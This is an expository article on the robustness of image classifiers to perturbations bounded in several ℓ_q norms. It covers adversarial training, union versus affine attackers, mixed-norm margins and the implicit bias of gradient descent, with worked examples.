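# Robustness to several perturbation norms at once: threat models, mixed-norm margins and guarantees

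## How norms measure attacks and margins

Robustness to several perturbation norms is a property of machine-learning classifiers, programs that take an input such as a photograph and return a label such as "cat" or "truck". A robust classifier keeps its label when somebody alters the input slightly. A norm measures the size of the alteration, and there are many norms to choose from. Researchers usually pick one, train the classifier to withstand changes that are small in that norm, and then test it with the same norm, but an attacker can use changes that are small in a different one.

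The yardsticks are norms. A computer stores an image as a list of numbers. In CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, each image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values apiece, so it is a list of 3,072 numbers, which researchers usually scale to run from 0 to 1. Call the list x. A perturbation δ is a second list of the same length, which the attacker adds to the first. If the classifier gets x + δ wrong although a person would see no difference that matters, x + δ is an adversarial example. A norm turns δ into a single number, its size, and the ℓ_q norm does it this way:

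$$\|\delta\|_q = \Big(\sum_j |\delta_j|^q\Big)^{1/q}$$

With q = 1, the norm is the sum of the absolute changes, and with q = 2, it is the Euclidean (straight-line) length. As q grows, the largest change counts for more, and the ℓ_∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any entry. *Adversarial Examples* (2018) also lists ℓ_0, the number of altered pixels, which is not strictly a norm because doubling a perturbation doesn't change the count.

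The ℓ_q ball of radius ε is the set of perturbations whose ℓ_q norm is at most ε. If an attacker may use any perturbation in that ball, ℓ_q is the attack norm.

### What each ball allows

An ℓ_∞ ball of radius 8/255 lets the attacker change every entry in the image by up to eight steps on the usual 255-step brightness scale. *Feature Squeezing* (2017) likewise describes the ℓ_∞ attacker as limited in how much each pixel can change but not in how many pixels can change.

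An ℓ_1 ball limits the total change across all entries. With radius 12, the attacker can move twelve entries from 0 to 1, or move all 3,072 entries by about one step each. The ℓ_2 ball falls between the ℓ_1 and ℓ_∞ cases. With radius 0.5, the attacker can move one entry by half its range, or all of them by a little over two steps each. Small changes to many entries add little to the ℓ_2 norm because squaring a small number makes it much smaller.

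These sets are very different. At a corner of the ℓ_∞ ball, every entry has moved by exactly 8/255. The ℓ_2 length of this perturbation is √3072 × 8/255, about 1.74, which is more than three times the ℓ_2 radius above. Its ℓ_1 length is 3072 × 8/255, about 96, or eight times the ℓ_1 budget. By contrast, flipping a single entry from 0 to 1 uses only a twelfth of the ℓ_1 budget, but the change is about 32 times the ℓ_∞ cap.

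Whether one ball swallows another depends on the radii. For any fixed δ the ℓ_q norm shrinks, or at least never grows, as q increases, so at equal radii the ℓ_1 ball lies inside the ℓ_2 ball, which lies inside the ℓ_∞ ball. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Provable robustness against all adversarial lp-perturbations for p ≥ 1*, give the exact condition for neither of two balls to contain the other. For attack norms ℓ_a and ℓ_b with a < b, in d dimensions, it is

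$$\varepsilon_b < \varepsilon_a < d^{\,1/a-1/b}\,\varepsilon_b$$

If the left inequality fails, the ℓ_a ball fits inside the ℓ_b ball, and if the right one fails, the whole ℓ_b ball, including its corners, fits inside the ℓ_a ball. For an ℓ_∞ radius of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, both inequalities hold for ℓ_2 radii between 0.03 and 1.74 and for ℓ_1 radii between 0.03 and 96. The ℓ_2 radius of 0.5 and the ℓ_1 radius of 12 are well inside these ranges.

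Attacks land in the parts of the balls that do not overlap. Croce and Hein attacked normally trained networks with ℓ_1 and ℓ_∞ perturbations, at the radii used in their experiments, and found that no adversarial example from either attack lay in the other norm's ball. Random sampling gives more mixed results. *Investigating the Corruption Robustness of Image Classifiers with Random Lp-norm Corruptions* (2023) reports an experiment with 1,000 random points from each of two balls in 3,072 dimensions. The ℓ_2 and ℓ_∞ balls covered largely different regions for a range of radii, but when the balls were ℓ_1 and ℓ_2, one mostly covered the other at most radii.

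That second result gives no assurance against an attacker, who can choose the extreme points that random sampling almost never hits. A typical random point in the ℓ_1 ball of radius 12 has its ℓ_1 length spread over many coordinates, so its ℓ_2 length is only about 0.3, while a corner of the ball has an ℓ_2 length of 12.

### Training against the worst perturbation

Ordinary training adjusts a classifier's parameters θ to make its average loss small, where the loss L is a number that grows as the classifier does worse on an example. Adversarial training lets an attacker move first. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a min-max problem, here with an ℓ_q ball as the allowed set:

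$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_q\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

The attacker solves the inner maximization by finding the δ in the ball that most increases the loss for a given classifier and example x with label y. The trainer solves the outer minimization by choosing parameters that keep this worst-case loss low.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a neural network of realistic size, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient ascent. The attack starts at a point in the ball, computes how the loss changes with each input entry, and takes a small step that raises the loss. If the step leaves the ball, the attack moves back to the nearest point inside. After repeated steps, the trainer updates θ on the perturbed image as if it were an ordinary training example.

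The attack gives only a lower bound on the worst-case loss. Mądry and colleagues reran it from 100,000 random starting points in the ℓ_∞ ball around individual test images, and the final losses were tightly clustered, with no outliers. They took this as evidence that gradient-based attacks would not find much higher losses, but acknowledged that isolated points with higher loss might still exist. Their CIFAR-10 network kept 46% accuracy against the strongest attacks they tried. These results are for the ℓ_∞ ball, but the min-max problem can be defined for any set of perturbations, so it extends to attackers who can use several norms.

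### The distance to a linear boundary

Linear classifiers allow an exact solution to the inner problem, and most of the theory starts with them. A linear classifier has one weight per input entry. It computes the score θ·x, the sum of each weight times its entry, and outputs +1 if the score is positive and −1 if negative. The decision boundary is the flat surface where θ·x = 0.

A perturbation δ changes a linear model's score by θ·δ, where θ is the weight vector. Cevher (2023), in *Mathematics of Data*, works out the worst case for an ℓ_∞ attacker who wants to raise the score and can change each entry by at most ε. The attacker raises each entry by ε where the weight is positive and lowers it by ε where the weight is negative. This raises the score by ε times the ℓ_1 norm of θ, which is the sum of the absolute weights. Lecturers at MIT use the same calculation to explain why linear models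 are vulnerable in high dimensions. The ℓ_1 norm of a weight vector with many entries is usually large, so a small change to each pixel adds up to a large change in score.

More generally, the most that an ℓ_q perturbation of size 1 can add to the score is the dual norm of θ, which is the ℓ_p norm with 1/p + 1/q = 1.

| Attack norm | Dual norm, on the weights | The attacker's best move |
|---|---|---|
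| ℓ_1 | ℓ_∞ (largest weight) | spend everything on the entry with the largest weight |
| ℓ_2 | ℓ_2 | change each entry in proportion to its weight |
| ℓ_∞ | ℓ_1 (sum of absolute weights) | change every entry by the full ε |

From here it is a short step to the distance between a point and the boundary. To reach the boundary, δ has to cancel the score exactly, so θ·δ = −θ·x. Hölder's inequality, a standard fact about dual norms, limits how much δ can do: |θ·δ| is at most $\|\theta\|_p\,\|\delta\|_q$. Put the two together and $\|\delta\|_q$ must be at least $|\theta\cdot x|/\|\theta\|_p$. The moves in the table, scaled to the right length, achieve that bound, so the ℓ_q distance from x to the boundary is

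$$\frac{|\theta\cdot x|}{\|\theta\|_p}$$

*Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (Prescott, Zhang and Evans, 2021) gives the full proof, with p and q swapped. The result is older than the study of adversarial examples. *Arbitrary-Norm Separating Plane* (Mangasarian, 1997) already gave an explicit formula for projecting a point onto a plane in any norm.

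For example, let x = (2, 1) and θ = (2, 1), so the score is 5. The distance to the boundary is 5/3 ≈ 1.67 in ℓ_∞, 5/√5 ≈ 2.24 in ℓ_2, and 5/2 = 2.5 in ℓ_1.

In high dimensions the gaps are much larger and can change which classifier is more robust. For example, two linear classifiers on CIFAR-10-sized inputs can both have weights of ℓ_2 length 1, with one putting all its weight on a single entry and the other spreading it evenly over all 3,072. A point at ℓ_2 distance 1 from both boundaries is also at ℓ_∞ distance 1 from the single-entry classifier's boundary, but only about 0.018, or fewer than five brightness steps, from the evenly spread classifier's. In ℓ_1 distance, the point is 1 from the first boundary and about 55 from the second. Cevher remarks that sparse linear models, those with few non-zero weights, are robust. This holds for the ℓ_∞ attacker in his example, but against an ℓ_1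 attacker sparse models are less robust than evenly spread ones.

### Margins

A training set consists of points x_i with labels y_i, each +1 or −1. It is linearly separable if some θ labels every point correctly, which means that y_i θ·x_i is positive for all i. Li, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, define the ℓ_q margin of such a classifier as

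$$\gamma_q(\theta) = \min_i \frac{y_i\,\theta\cdot x_i}{\|\theta\|_p}$$

By the distance formula, this is the ℓ_q distance from the boundary to the closest training point. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive constant doesn't change this distance, so only the direction of θ matters. The maximum-margin classifier for ℓ_q is the direction with the largest margin, and γ_q, without the θ, denotes this largest margin. For q = 2, this classifier is the hard-margin support vector machine.

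If the attack radius is below γ_q, the maximum-margin classifier labels every training point correctly whatever the attacker does, but if the radius is above γ_q, every linear classifier has at least one training point that the attacker can push across the boundary.

Maximizing the margin under different norms generally gives different classifiers. Suppose the training set is the single point (2, 1) with label +1. The best direction for ℓ_2 is (2, 1). For ℓ_∞ it is (1, 0), which ignores the second entry and has an ℓ_∞ margin of 2. For ℓ_1 it is (1, 1). An ℓ_∞ attack with radius 1.8 defeats the ℓ_2 classifier, whose ℓ_∞ margin is 1.67, but fails against (1, 0).

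### Where plain gradient descent ends up

A separable training set usually has infinitely many separating directions. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) notes this for data with more dimensions than training points, and adds that only some of those directions do well on new data. The training loss does not determine which direction the algorithm reaches. The algorithm's tendency to reach a particular one is its implicit bias.

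In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) studied a linear classifier trained on clean data, with no attacker. Gradient descent repeatedly changes the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. They proved that with a small enough fixed step size and a loss that has an exponential tail, such as the logistic loss, the direction of the weights converges to the ℓ_2 maximum-margin classifier from any starting point, even though the objective does not include a margin.

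The reason is easiest to see with the exponential loss, where a correctly classified point contributes e^(−s), with s its score times its label. The loss never reaches zero, so the weights keep growing forever. As they grow, the contributions of other points become exponentially smaller than those of the points with the smallest s, so the updates are eventually almost entirely sums of these few closest points, the support vectors. The optimality conditions of the ℓ_2 maximum-margin problem require the weight vector to be a non-negative combination of the support vectors.

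The same picture explains why progress is slow. After t steps the closest points have scores of roughly log t, so each adds about e^(−log t) = 1/t to the gradient, and steps of size 1/t add up to only log t. Soudry and colleagues showed that the error in direction shrinks like 1/log t for almost every dataset, while the loss falls like 1/t. Halving the error in direction therefore requires squaring the number of steps, say from a thousand to a million, while the loss drops a thousandfold. *Faster Margin Maximization Rates for Generic and Adversarially Robust Optimization Methods* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) lists faster rates from later work, in which the shortfall in margin shrinks like 1/√T or 1/T over T steps with more aggressive step sizes, and like 1/T² with momentum.

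The ℓ_2 norm here comes from gradient descent, whose steps are measured in Euclidean length. Soudry and colleagues stress that other algorithms have different biases. Clean training with gradient descent therefore converges toward the classifier with the largest ℓ_2 margin, even if the eventual attacker's perturbations are bounded in ℓ_∞. When training includes those perturbations, both norms matter, which gives rise to the mixed-norm margin.

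### Two ways to name a margin

Every margin involves two norms, one on the perturbation and its dual on the weights, and researchers disagree about which to name the margin after. Li and colleagues use the perturbation norm. Wang and colleagues use the weight norm, and so do Soudry and colleagues when they say that AdaBoost, an older algorithm that adjusts one weight at a time, tends toward a large "L_1 margin". This margin measures distance in the ℓ_∞ norm.

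Because of this clash, papers can describe the same theorem differently. Steepest descent is a version of gradient descent that measures its steps in an arbitrary norm, and Gunasekar and colleagues proved in 2018 where it ends up. Wang and colleagues report that it finds the maximum margin in that norm, and Li and colleagues report that it finds the maximum margin in the dual norm. Both descriptions are correct, but the two norms coincide only for ℓ_2, which is its own dual.

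From here on, we name each margin after the attack norm. The ℓ_∞ margin is the smallest ℓ_∞ distance from a training point to the boundary, where each distance is the point's score divided by the ℓ_1 norm of the weights.

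## The attacker's options and the mixed-norm margin

An attacker with several norm balls may be limited to one ball per input, or may be allowed to add perturbations from different balls together. A classifier that withstands the first attacker can fail against the second, so a claim of robustness to "several norms" needs to specify how the attacker may use them.

### Union risk and average risk

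Let S_1 to S_n be sets of allowed perturbations, for example an ℓ_1 ball and an ℓ_∞ ball. For a single set S, the adversarial risk of a classifier f is the share of inputs for which S contains some perturbation that makes f wrong:

$$R(f;S)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S}\mathbf{1}\{f(x+\delta)\neq y\}\Big]$$

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, extend this to several sets in two ways:

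$$R_{\max}=R(f;\,S_1\cup\dots\cup S_n),\qquad R_{\text{avg}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}R(f;S_i)$$

R_max is the risk against the union attacker, who attacks each input with whichever set contains a successful perturbation. Union accuracy is 1 − R_max. R_avg is the average of the risks against n separate attackers, each confined to one set.

Suppose an ℓ_1 attack and an ℓ_∞ attack each fool a classifier on 30% of inputs. The average risk is 30%, whether or not the attacks succeed on the same inputs. The union risk is 30% if they succeed on the same inputs and 60% if they succeed on entirely different ones. In general, the union risk is at least the largest of the single-set risks and at most their sum.

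Tramèr and Boneh think that the average risk shows most clearly how robustness to one perturbation type trades off against robustness to another, but that the union risk is the more natural measure for security because a real attacker needs only one perturbation that works. The union risk is never below the average, so a proof that the average must be high also covers the union attacker. They use this to show that some pairs of perturbation types are mutually exclusive, meaning that no classifier can do better than guessing against both.

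Tramèr and Boneh point out that an ensemble of two classifiers, each robust to one perturbation type, may be robust to neither type, because the attacker can target whichever member is weak against the perturbation used.

### Attackers who combine perturbations

The union attacker's perturbation must fit entirely within one of the allowed norm balls. On CIFAR-10, with an ℓ_∞ radius of 8/255 and an ℓ_1 radius of 12, the attacker can shift every entry by eight brightness steps or move twelve entries from 0 to 1, but not both.

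Tramèr and Boneh introduced the affine attacker, who combines perturbations from two sets. The attacker picks a weight β between 0 and 1, then adds a perturbation from the first set scaled by β to one from the second set scaled by 1 − β. For norm balls, scaling the set means scaling its radius. With β = 1/2, the attacker in the CIFAR-10 example can shift every entry by four steps and also move six entries across their whole range. The attacker can choose a different β for each input, and setting β to 0 or 1 allows the same perturbations as the union attacker, so the affine attacker is at least as strong.

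The full-sum attacker gets both budgets in full, so it can shift every entry by eight steps and then add another 12 units of ℓ_1 change. This is a much larger allowance, but a full-sum attacker with two balls is never stronger than an affine attacker whose radii are twice as large. Any sum of two perturbations is twice their midpoint, which the affine attacker can reach at the original radii with β = 1/2, so doubling the radii lets it reach the sum.

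### What each attacker does to a linear score

For a linear classifier, every one of these attackers comes down to a penalty. By the duality of the previous section, an ℓ_q perturbation of size ε can lower yθ·x, the score times the label, by at most ε‖θ‖_p, so the worst-case score is

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_q\le\varepsilon} y\,\theta\cdot(x+\delta)\;=\;y\,\theta\cdot x-\varepsilon\|\theta\|_p$$

The penalty doesn't depend on x, and the same perturbation is the worst one for every point, apart from a change of sign for the other label. Li and colleagues can therefore write the exponential loss of an attacked point without the inner maximization of adversarial training, as exp(−yθ·x + ε‖θ‖_p). Gradient descent on this loss is the same as adversarial training with the exact worst perturbation.

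For two balls, in norms ℓ_a and ℓ_b with radii ε_a and ε_b, the single-ball penalties P_a and P_b are each that ball's radius times the corresponding dual norm of θ.

| Attacker | May add to x | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| one ball | δ_a | P_a |
| union | δ_a or δ_b | the larger of P_a and P_b |
| affine | βδ_a + (1 − β)δ_b | the larger of P_a and P_b |
| full-sum | δ_a + δ_b | P_a + P_b |

The union attacker uses whichever ball gives the larger penalty. The full-sum attacker chooses the two perturbations independently, so their full penalties add.

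The affine attacker's damage is βP_a + (1 − β)P_b, a weighted average of the two penalties, so it can't exceed the larger one. The attacker does best by putting all the weight on the ball with the larger penalty, as the union attacker does. Tramèr and Boneh used this to prove that a linear classifier has the same risk against both attackers, whatever the distribution of the data. Their proof also covers models that are linear only within the balls around the data points.

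How much the full-sum attacker gains over the union attacker depends on the weights. We can compare them on the two CIFAR-10-sized classifiers from the previous section, both with weights of ℓ_2 length 1, using an ℓ_∞ ball of radius 8/255, an ℓ_2 ball of radius 0.5 and an ℓ_1 ball of radius 12. (This ignores the requirement that pixel values stay between 0 and 1.) For the classifier with evenly spread weights, the penalties are about 1.74, 0.5 and 0.22. The union attacker uses ℓ_∞ for a penalty of 1.74, while the full-sum attacker combines all three for 2.46. For the classifier with all its weight on one entry, the penalties are 0.03, 0.5 and 12, so the union attacker uses ℓ_1, and adding the other two balls raises the penalty by only 4%. The full-sum attacker gains most when the penalties are close to each other. A classifier tuned against the union attacker tends to end up with similar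 penalties, because lowering the largest usually raises the others.

### Where mixing does help

The equality between the union and affine attackers depends on the classifier being linear and on damage shrinking in proportion to the budget. Tramèr and Boneh give an example of each condition failing.

In their non-linear example, each input has one strong entry, which equals the label about 98% of the time, and d weak entries, each with a mean of 2/√d times the label and noise of standard deviation 1. The ℓ_∞ radius is 3/√d and the ℓ_1 radius is 3. An affine attacker who puts two-thirds of the weight on ℓ_∞ can shift every weak entry by 2/√d, which cancels the mean. The remaining third gives an ℓ_1 budget of 1, which is just enough to set the strong entry to zero. The perturbed input then no longer depends on the label, so every classifier has a risk of at least 50%.

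The union attacker has to choose between an ℓ_∞ and an ℓ_1 perturbation. In high dimensions, the ℓ_∞ perturbation is too small to change the strong entry much, while the ℓ_1 perturbation can flip the strong entry's sign but has little effect on the combined evidence of the weak entries. Tramèr and Boneh construct a classifier that takes a weighted sum of the weak entries and the sign of the strong entry. Because the classifier uses only the sign, pushing the strong entry further past zero does no more damage. Its risk against the union attacker is at most 35%. No linear classifier can achieve this, because its union risk would equal its affine risk, which is at least 50%.

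The other example combines ℓ_∞ noise with small rotations and shifts of the image, and here the affine attacker can have an advantage even against a linear classifier. In a simplified model, a rotation moves one important entry to any of N positions. If the most damaging move is to an adjacent position, it uses only a 2/N share of the rotation budget, and the attacker can use the remaining share for noise. For a linear model, halving the radius of a norm ball always halves the damage, but halving the rotation budget may not.

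Neural networks aren't linear, so how closely the equality holds for them has to be measured. Tramèr and Boneh trained a CIFAR-10 network against ℓ_1 and ℓ_∞ attacks, and its accuracy was 61.1% against the union attacker and 58.0% against the affine attacker. For a network trained against ℓ_∞ noise and rotations, the drop was larger, from 65.7% to 56.0%. With the same pair of attacks on MNIST's handwritten digits, accuracy fell from 83.8% to 62.6%. Tramèr and Boneh read the ℓ_1 and ℓ_∞ result as agreeing with the linear theory, which seems fair as an approximation, though there was still a gap of about three points.

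### The mixed-norm margin

The phrase "mixed norm" also appears in work on an attacker who has only one norm. The ℓ_2 norm comes from gradient descent and the ℓ_q norm from the attack used in training, and the two meet in a single quantity:

$$\gamma_{2,q}(\varepsilon)=\max_{\|\theta\|_2=1}\;\min_i\;\min_{\|\delta_i\|_q\le\varepsilon}y_i\,\theta\cdot(x_i+\delta_i)$$

This is the mixed-norm margin. The q is the attack norm, and the 2 refers to the remaining Euclidean distance to the boundary, not to an attacker with an ℓ_2 budget. Wang and colleagues call this margin the mix-norm margin or robust margin, and Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, call it the robust maximum margin.

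The margin γ_{2,q}(ε) is the ordinary ℓ_2 margin of an enlarged dataset, in which each training point is replaced by an ℓ_q ball of radius ε around it and every point in the ball keeps the label of its centre. For ℓ_∞ in two dimensions, the ball is a square with sides of 2ε. The direction that achieves this margin, u_{2,q}(ε), is the enlarged dataset's maximum-margin classifier. Li and colleagues proved that gradient descent with ℓ_q adversarial training converges to this direction.

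Since the penalty is the same for every training point, it comes out of the minimum:

$$\gamma_{2,q}(\varepsilon)=\max_{\|\theta\|_2=1}\Big[\min_i y_i\,\theta\cdot x_i-\varepsilon\|\theta\|_p\Big]$$

So the classifier trades some clean ℓ_2 margin for a smaller dual norm. The mixed-norm margin is positive exactly when ε is below γ_q, the largest ℓ_q margin, because that is when some θ has clean scores that all exceed the penalty.

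### Two equivalent problems

Li and colleagues show that the same direction solves two other problems. One is a robust version of the support vector machine:

$$\min_\theta\ \tfrac12\|\theta\|_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i\,\theta\cdot x_i\ \ge\ 1+\varepsilon\|\theta\|_p\ \text{ for all } i$$

An ordinary support vector machine requires yθ·x to be at least 1 at every training point, and the robust version requires this to hold after the attack. Minimizing the length of θ under the robust constraints maximizes the mixed-norm margin. The vector u_{2,q}(ε) has length 1 and a worst-case score of γ_{2,q}(ε), so dividing it by γ_{2,q}(ε) gives a vector of length 1/γ_{2,q}(ε) whose worst-case score is 1, which satisfies the constraints. No shorter vector can satisfy them, because scaling it to length 1 would give a margin larger than γ_{2,q}(ε), which is the maximum.

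The other problem keeps the ordinary constraints and changes the norm on the weights:

$$\min_\theta\ \|\theta\|_2+\eta\|\theta\|_p\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i\,\theta\cdot x_i\ge 1\ \text{ for all } i$$

Here η is a positive number that depends on ε and the data. Li and colleagues get its existence from the optimality conditions of the robust support vector machine, and a short calculation also gives its value. Write γ for γ_{2,q}(ε) and m(θ) for the smallest clean value of y_iθ·x_i. By the definition of γ, every θ satisfies m(θ) − ε‖θ‖_p ≤ γ‖θ‖_2. Moving the penalty to the other side gives

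$$m(\theta)\ \le\ \gamma\|\theta\|_2+\varepsilon\|\theta\|_p\ =\ \gamma\Big(\|\theta\|_2+\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma}\|\theta\|_p\Big)$$

with equality only in the direction u_{2,q}(ε). That direction therefore has the largest possible ratio of m(θ) to ‖θ‖_2 + η‖θ‖_p, with η = ε/γ. This weight norm is a mixture of two norms, which is why Li and colleagues speak of a "mixed-norm" margin.

### Where the two lines of work meet

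The middle expression in that inequality, γ‖θ‖_2 + ε‖θ‖_p, is also the penalty that a full-sum attacker imposes with an ℓ_2 ball of radius γ and an ℓ_q ball of radius ε. So training against one attack norm gives a guarantee against a particular combination of two norms. On the training points, the classifier u_{2,q}(ε) withstands any ℓ_q perturbation of size up to ε plus any ℓ_2 perturbation smaller than γ_{2,q}(ε).

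The proof is that after the worst ℓ_q perturbation, every training point still has a score of at least γ_{2,q}(ε) on the correct side. Since θ has length 1, an ℓ_2 perturbation of size ρ can lower that score by at most ρ.

If the attacker's ℓ_2 radius is at least the mixed-norm margin γ_{2,q}(ε), every linear classifier has at least one training point that the combined perturbation can move onto or across the boundary. The margin is therefore the exact limit on how much ℓ_2 perturbation a linear classifier can tolerate on top of an ℓ_q attack of size ε.

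This guarantee is narrower than "robust to several norms" suggests. The trainer chooses ε, but the data then determine the ℓ_2 allowance, which shrinks to zero as ε approaches γ_q. The second norm is always ℓ_2 because gradient descent has ℓ_2 geometry. If the attacker's other ball is a large ℓ_1 ball, training against ℓ_∞ can reduce robustness, as the example at the end of this section shows.

### Comparison with single-norm margins

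When the attack norm is ℓ_2, the two norms coincide. Every candidate θ has ‖θ‖_2 = 1, so the penalty is ε for all of them, and

$$\gamma_{2,2}(\varepsilon)=\gamma_2-\varepsilon$$

The attack lowers the margin by its full radius but leaves the best direction unchanged.

Under an ℓ_∞ attack the penalty is ε‖θ‖_1, which varies with direction. A vector of ℓ_2 length 1 has an ℓ_1 norm of at least 1, so the penalty is at least ε and the mixed-norm margin is at most γ_2 − ε. For a lower bound, use the ℓ_2 maximum-margin classifier u_2. It has a clean margin of γ_2 and pays ε‖u_2‖_1, and the best direction can't do worse than that:

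$$\gamma_2-\varepsilon\|u_2\|_1\ \le\ \gamma_{2,\infty}(\varepsilon)\ \le\ \gamma_2-\varepsilon$$

The gap between the bounds is small if u_2 has only a few large weights. If u_2 is spread evenly over the 3,072 entries of a CIFAR-10 image, ‖u_2‖_1 is about 55, and the lower bound is negative for any ε above γ_2/55.

Wang and colleagues use the same argument, for any attack norm, to show that the mixed-norm margin is positive whenever ε is below γ_2/‖u_2‖_p, the ℓ_q margin of the ℓ_2 maximum-margin classifier. This condition is sufficient but stricter than necessary, since the true limit is γ_q and a different classifier may have a larger ℓ_q margin.

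An ℓ_1 attack of the same radius is milder. The dual of the ℓ_1 norm is the largest absolute weight, which is at most 1 for a weight vector of length 1, so γ_{2,1}(ε) is at least γ_2 − ε.

As ε grows from 0 to γ_q, the best direction moves from the ℓ_2 maximum-margin classifier toward the ℓ_q one. This follows from the formula η = ε/γ_{2,q}(ε). At ε = 0, η is zero and the weight norm is just the ℓ_2 norm. As ε approaches γ_q, the mixed-norm margin γ_{2,q}(ε) approaches zero, so η grows without limit and the ℓ_p part of the weight norm dominates.

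Li and colleagues illustrate this with the point (10, 1), labelled +1, and its mirror image (−10, −1), labelled −1. The ℓ_2 maximum-margin direction is (10, 1)/√101, and the ℓ_∞ one is (1, 0). ℓ_∞ adversarial training with ε = 0.5 finds (19, 1)/√362, which lies between the two. This is the direction of (9.5, 0.5), obtained by subtracting 0.5 from each entry of (10, 1), which gives the corner nearest the origin in the square of allowed perturbations around that point.

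In this example the direction reaches (1, 0) at ε = 1, well below γ_∞ = 10, and stays there. From ε = 1 on, the attacker can erase the second entry completely, so putting weight on it only adds to the penalty.

### A worked example with two points

Feng and Paudice use a dataset of two points, (1/2, 1/4) and (1/2, 1/2), both labelled +1, with an ℓ_∞ attack of radius 1/4. The classifier's boundary is a line through the origin, and the classifier has to keep both points on the positive side. For all the directions below, (1/2, 1/4) is at least as close to the boundary as the other point, so only its distance matters.

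Without an attack, the best direction is (2, 1)/√5, which points straight at (1/2, 1/4). Its margin is 0.559, compared with 0.5 for (1, 0). Under the ℓ_∞ attack, the margin of (2, 1)/√5 falls by 0.25 × 3/√5 ≈ 0.335, to 0.224, while that of (1, 0) falls by 0.25, to 0.25. The direction (1, 0) is now the best of all, so γ_{2,∞}(0.25) = 0.25. The bounds given earlier put this value between 0.224 and 0.309.

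For ε up to 0.25, the best direction points at the nearest corner of the square, (0.5 − ε, 0.25 − ε), and the margin is that corner's distance from the origin.

| ε (ℓ_∞) | Best direction | γ_{2,∞}(ε) | η = ε/γ_{2,∞}(ε) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.894, 0.447) | 0.559 | 0 |
| 0.1 | (0.936, 0.351) | 0.427 | 0.23 |
| 0.2 | (0.986, 0.164) | 0.304 | 0.66 |
| 0.25 | (1, 0) | 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.4 | (1, 0) | 0.1 | 4 |

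The margin reaches zero at ε = γ_∞ = 0.5. The condition of Wang and colleagues guarantees a positive margin only up to about ε = 0.417.

At ε = 0.25, the classifier (1, 0) withstands any ℓ_∞ perturbation of that size combined with any ℓ_2 perturbation smaller than 0.25. It is less robust to ℓ_1 perturbations than the classifier it replaced, (2, 1)/√5. The ℓ_1 distance from (1/2, 1/4) to the boundary is 0.5 for (1, 0), which has all its weight on one entry, and 0.625 for (2, 1)/√5.

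The attacker can now also use an ℓ_1 ball of radius 0.4. The table shows the worst-case score of (1/2, 1/4) for four directions, each scaled to ℓ_2 length 1. It includes (1, 1)/√2 because that direction is the best against the ℓ_1 ball alone.

| Direction | No attack | ℓ_∞, 0.25 | ℓ_1, 0.4 | Union | Full sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.100 | 0.100 | −0.150 |
| (2, 1)/√5 | 0.559 | 0.224 | 0.201 | 0.201 | −0.134 |
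| (5, 3)/√34 | 0.557 | 0.214 | 0.214 | 0.214 | −0.129 |
| (1, 1)/√2 | 0.530 | 0.177 | 0.247 | 0.177 | −0.106 |

The best direction against the union attacker is (5, 3)/√34, where the two penalties are equal and the margin is about 0.214. Turning toward (1, 0) raises the ℓ_1 penalty faster than the clean score, and turning toward (1, 1) lowers the margin against the ℓ_∞ attack. The ℓ_∞ attack alone moved the best direction from (2, 1)/√5 toward the first axis, and adding the ℓ_1 ball moves it back past (2, 1)/√5.

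The same example shows why the affine attacker gains nothing over the union attacker. The ℓ_∞ square around (1/2, 1/4) has a corner at (0.25, 0), and the ℓ_1 diamond around the same point has one at (0.1, 0.25). By mixing the two attacks, the affine attacker can reach any point on the segment between these corners, including the one nearest the origin, roughly (0.18, 0.11), which lies outside both shapes. But every point on the segment has the same score, 0.214, under the weight vector (5, 3)/√34, so the union attacker can do just as much damage by moving the input to either corner.

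The full-sum attacker defeats every linear classifier here. The ℓ_∞ perturbation moves (1/2, 1/4) to (1/4, 0), and then 0.25 of the ℓ_1 budget moves it to the origin, where every θ gives a score of zero. The attacker can use the remaining 0.15 to push the point across the boundary.

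## Proofs that adversarial training finds the largest mixed-norm margin

Li and colleagues proved that adversarial training on separable data turns the weights toward u_{2,q}(ε), the direction with the largest mixed-norm margin. Their theorem covers a linear classifier with the exponential loss, trained from zero weights against a single ℓ_q ball, with training points scaled to ℓ_2 length at most 1. Later papers improved the speed and the treatment of ℓ_∞ attacks, which the original proof handled poorly.

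### The loss below and above the threshold

Let s_i(θ) be the worst-case score of training point i, which is its clean score minus the attacker's penalty. With n training points, the trainer minimizes

$$L(\theta)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}e^{-s_i(\theta)},\qquad s_i(\theta)=y_i\,\theta\cdot x_i-\varepsilon\|\theta\|_p$$

Each round of adversarial training is a gradient step on L. The first step uses the clean points, because at θ = 0 no perturbation changes any score.

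The outcome of training depends on whether ε is below or above γ_q, the largest ℓ_q margin. If ε is below γ_q, we can scale the ℓ_q maximum-margin classifier so that its dual norm is 1, then multiply its weights by a growing factor a. Every worst-case score is then at least a(γ_q − ε), so the loss approaches zero as a grows. As in clean training, the loss never reaches zero, so it has no finite minimizer and the weights grow without bound.

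If ε is above γ_q, every classifier has at least one training point whose worst-case score is at most −(ε − γ_q)‖θ‖_p. The loss is therefore at least $e^{(\varepsilon-\gamma_q)\|\theta\|_p}/n$, which explodes for large weights, and the minimizer is finite. Li and colleagues show that it also minimizes the clean loss plus an explicit penalty on the dual norm:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}e^{-y_i\,\theta\cdot x_i}+\lambda\|\theta\|_p$$

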